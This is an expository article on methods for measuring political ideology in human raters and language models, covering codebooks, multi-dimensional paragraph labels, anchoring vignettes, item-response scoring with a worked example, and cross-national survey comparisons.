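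The study collected 88,110 responses from 11 models, using 30 versions of each prompt. The compass test made GPT-3.5 look more left-wing than the survey questions did, but individual statements can have the opposite effect. GPT-3.5 agreed with a compass statement that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer. It also agreed with a survey statement that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, which counts as left-wing, although plenty of voters would accept both statements.

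With better questions, raters no longer have to know what "left" means, but whoever writes the codebook still has to decide which answers are left-wing. Two of the researchers decided this themselves, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, and they justify the two axes with research on the American public. A Slovak codebook might well assign some of the cultural statements differently.

### Separate labels for each paragraph

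The answers that people rate also need labels, and one answer can discuss several subjects. Sinno, Oviedo and colleagues (2021), in *Political Ideology and Polarization*, labelled 721 paragraphs from American news articles about the federal budget, published between 1947 and 1974. Each paragraph could be labelled liberal, conservative or neutral on up to three dimensions (economic, social and foreign). They began with the economic and social dimensions and added the foreign one after a trial on 300 articles, because tariffs and trade didn't fit the other two.

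Before the annotators discussed their labels, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.68 on foreign policy, 0.44 on the economy and 0.39 on social questions. They then settled their differences in meetings. In 78% of the articles, at least two of the labels differed in direction, counting neutral as a direction, which is a good reason not to give one label to an article, let alone a newspaper.

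The work took about 150 hours, or 12 minutes per paragraph. At that speed, a million paragraphs would take about 208,000 hours, so a large collection would need a language model as annotator, and the model would need checking.

The definitions are American, but splitting them into dimensions makes them easier to use abroad. An answer recommending a wealth tax would be liberal only on the economic dimension. The German's own opinions are harder to label. Free trade and openness to immigration both count as liberal on the foreign dimension, so he would be liberal on one issue and conservative on the other, and an annotator would probably write "neutral".

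### Anchoring vignettes for raters

The German places himself at 5, the midpoint of the scale from 0 to 10. He puts the invented leftist at 2 and the invented rightist at 7, so his corrected position is (5 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 0.6, a little closer to the rightist than to the leftist.

A different pair could show which sense of "liberal" a rater has in mind. One invented voter wants lower taxes and opposes same-sex marriage, while the other wants higher taxes and supports it. A rater who calls the first voter more liberal is using the economic sense. With two short questions, the company could split its German liberals into two groups before comparing them with Americans.

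Writing the descriptions takes more care than asking raters about them, because local specialists have to check that each one means the same thing in every language. Some raters will place the described leftist to the right of the described rightist, which makes the result of the correction formula meaningless, or place both at the same point, which makes the formula divide by zero. Dropping those raters would be a mistake, because they are the ones who understand the label differently.

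### A shared item bank for people and models

An item bank is a collection of survey questions whose properties researchers have already estimated. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the scale on which the bank places people has no natural zero or unit. Researchers therefore have to choose both. Ibrahim and colleagues put zero at the world's median respondent and use one standard deviation of human opinion as the unit.

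They estimated each question's two numbers, b (where half of people agree) and a (how sharply it separates people), from human answers alone, and then kept them fixed. To score a new respondent, they try out many possible positions and ask how well each one explains the answers. Suppose the German agrees with two right-wing economic statements, A (a = 1, b = 0) and B (a = 2, b = 1). With only three possible positions, the calculation looks like this:

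| Position | Starting weight | Chance of agreeing with A | Chance of agreeing with B | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.030 | 24% |
| +1 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.091 | 75% |

His score is the weighted average, −0.01 + 0 + 0.75 = 0.74. The real calculation uses 61 positions between −4 and +4. A chatbot that gives the same two answers also gets 0.74, and because a and b stay fixed, adding chatbots would not change any human's score.

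If a label uses the spread of opinion in a country as well as the average, it can state what share of people there a model is more liberal than. On social questions, Israel and South Korea have almost the same average (+0.08 and +0.10, where higher is more conservative), but Israelis' opinions vary much more, with a standard deviation of 0.78 against 0.30. If opinions follow a bell curve, a model at −0.5 is more liberal than 77% of Israelis and 98% of South Koreans, a difference that a comparison with national averages would miss.

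In the working paper *Locating LLM expressed ideology in the global distribution of political attitudes*, Kaufman, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used the bank to place 65 language models relative to world opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues quote two of its results, one placing a model at the 31st percentile of world opinion and the other finding a model more socially liberal than three quarters of the population in 74 of 137 countries. They don't name the models or give the spread across all 65, so these figures are more useful as examples of the method than as a description of chatbots in general. The working paper also uses the correlations between people's social and economic views as a benchmark for coherence, so a model whose social and economic views are unrelated looks incoherent compared with Americans but ordinary compared with most of the world.

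The Economist used World Values Survey questions to compare 25 models with countries instead of individuals. According to Mediafax's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică vizibilă*, a Romanian news report, nearly all the models scored as progressive and secular, some more so than Sweden. The comparison doesn't show how many Swedes share the models' views.

The choice of questions in the bank can shift a score. On social questions, people scored 0.61 standard deviations more conservative in a recent round of the European Social Survey than in the World Values Survey, and the difference had the same direction in all eight countries the surveys shared. A company that gave Germans one questionnaire and Brazilians the other could mistake this for a national difference, so everyone should answer the same questions. They should also answer enough of them, because estimation error makes up 35% to 40%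 of the raw variation between people in the same country.

An average can also hide opposing positions on different issues. The bank's social scale includes immigration, so the German's support for same-sex marriage and his wish for less immigration cancel out. Models have the same problem. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with American survey respondents and finds that most models combine strongly partisan positions on individual issues, and that their overall position depends on the comparison group.

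The questions may also not work the same way for models as for people. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and a large Mistral model tended to choose middle answers. Such answers make a model look close to people who avoid the ends of a scale, whatever those people's politics.

Studies in other fields have used question difficulties estimated from people to analyze language models' responses. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fixes the difficulty of hate-speech questions at values estimated from human ratings, then places language models on that scale as raters. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) uses questionnaires about PCs and mobile devices. It re-estimates each question's difficulty from models' answers and compares it with the human value. A political question whose difficulty differed a lot between models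 and people would be a poor choice for scoring chatbots.

### When a simple label is enough

A label takes seconds to collect, and most people will give one. In some countries, self-placement also predicts social views reasonably well. These include Switzerland (a correlation of +0.46) and Italy (+0.45), as well as the United States, France and Austria.

The cost argument is stronger for texts than for raters. If each policy question takes ten seconds, 1,000 raters would need about 33 hours in total to answer a dozen each. At the 16 euros an hour that Ceron and colleagues paid, that is about 530 euros, which is little for a company already paying those people to rate answers.

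The better argument for using labels is that many studies never compare countries. If all the raters are American and gave their answers within a year or so, inversion and offset between countries cannot distort the results, and drift hardly can. "Liberal" is a convenient summary in such a study, as long as nobody later merges the data with a German set. A label is also the right measure when the question is about identity, such as whether people who call themselves conservative trust a chatbot less.

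Limiting a label to one country does not always give it a consistent meaning. Older and younger Japanese voters disagree about which parties are conservative, and Chinese respondents' left-right answers hardly matched the answers they gave a month later. A researcher can check for this by asking everyone for a label and also asking a random 100 people in each country for their views on a dozen policies, which costs about 53 euros per country. A sample of 100 estimates the correlation between labels and policy views to within about 0.2 either way. That is precise enough to distinguish the United States from Slovakia, but not Slovakia from a country where the label is unrelated to policy views.
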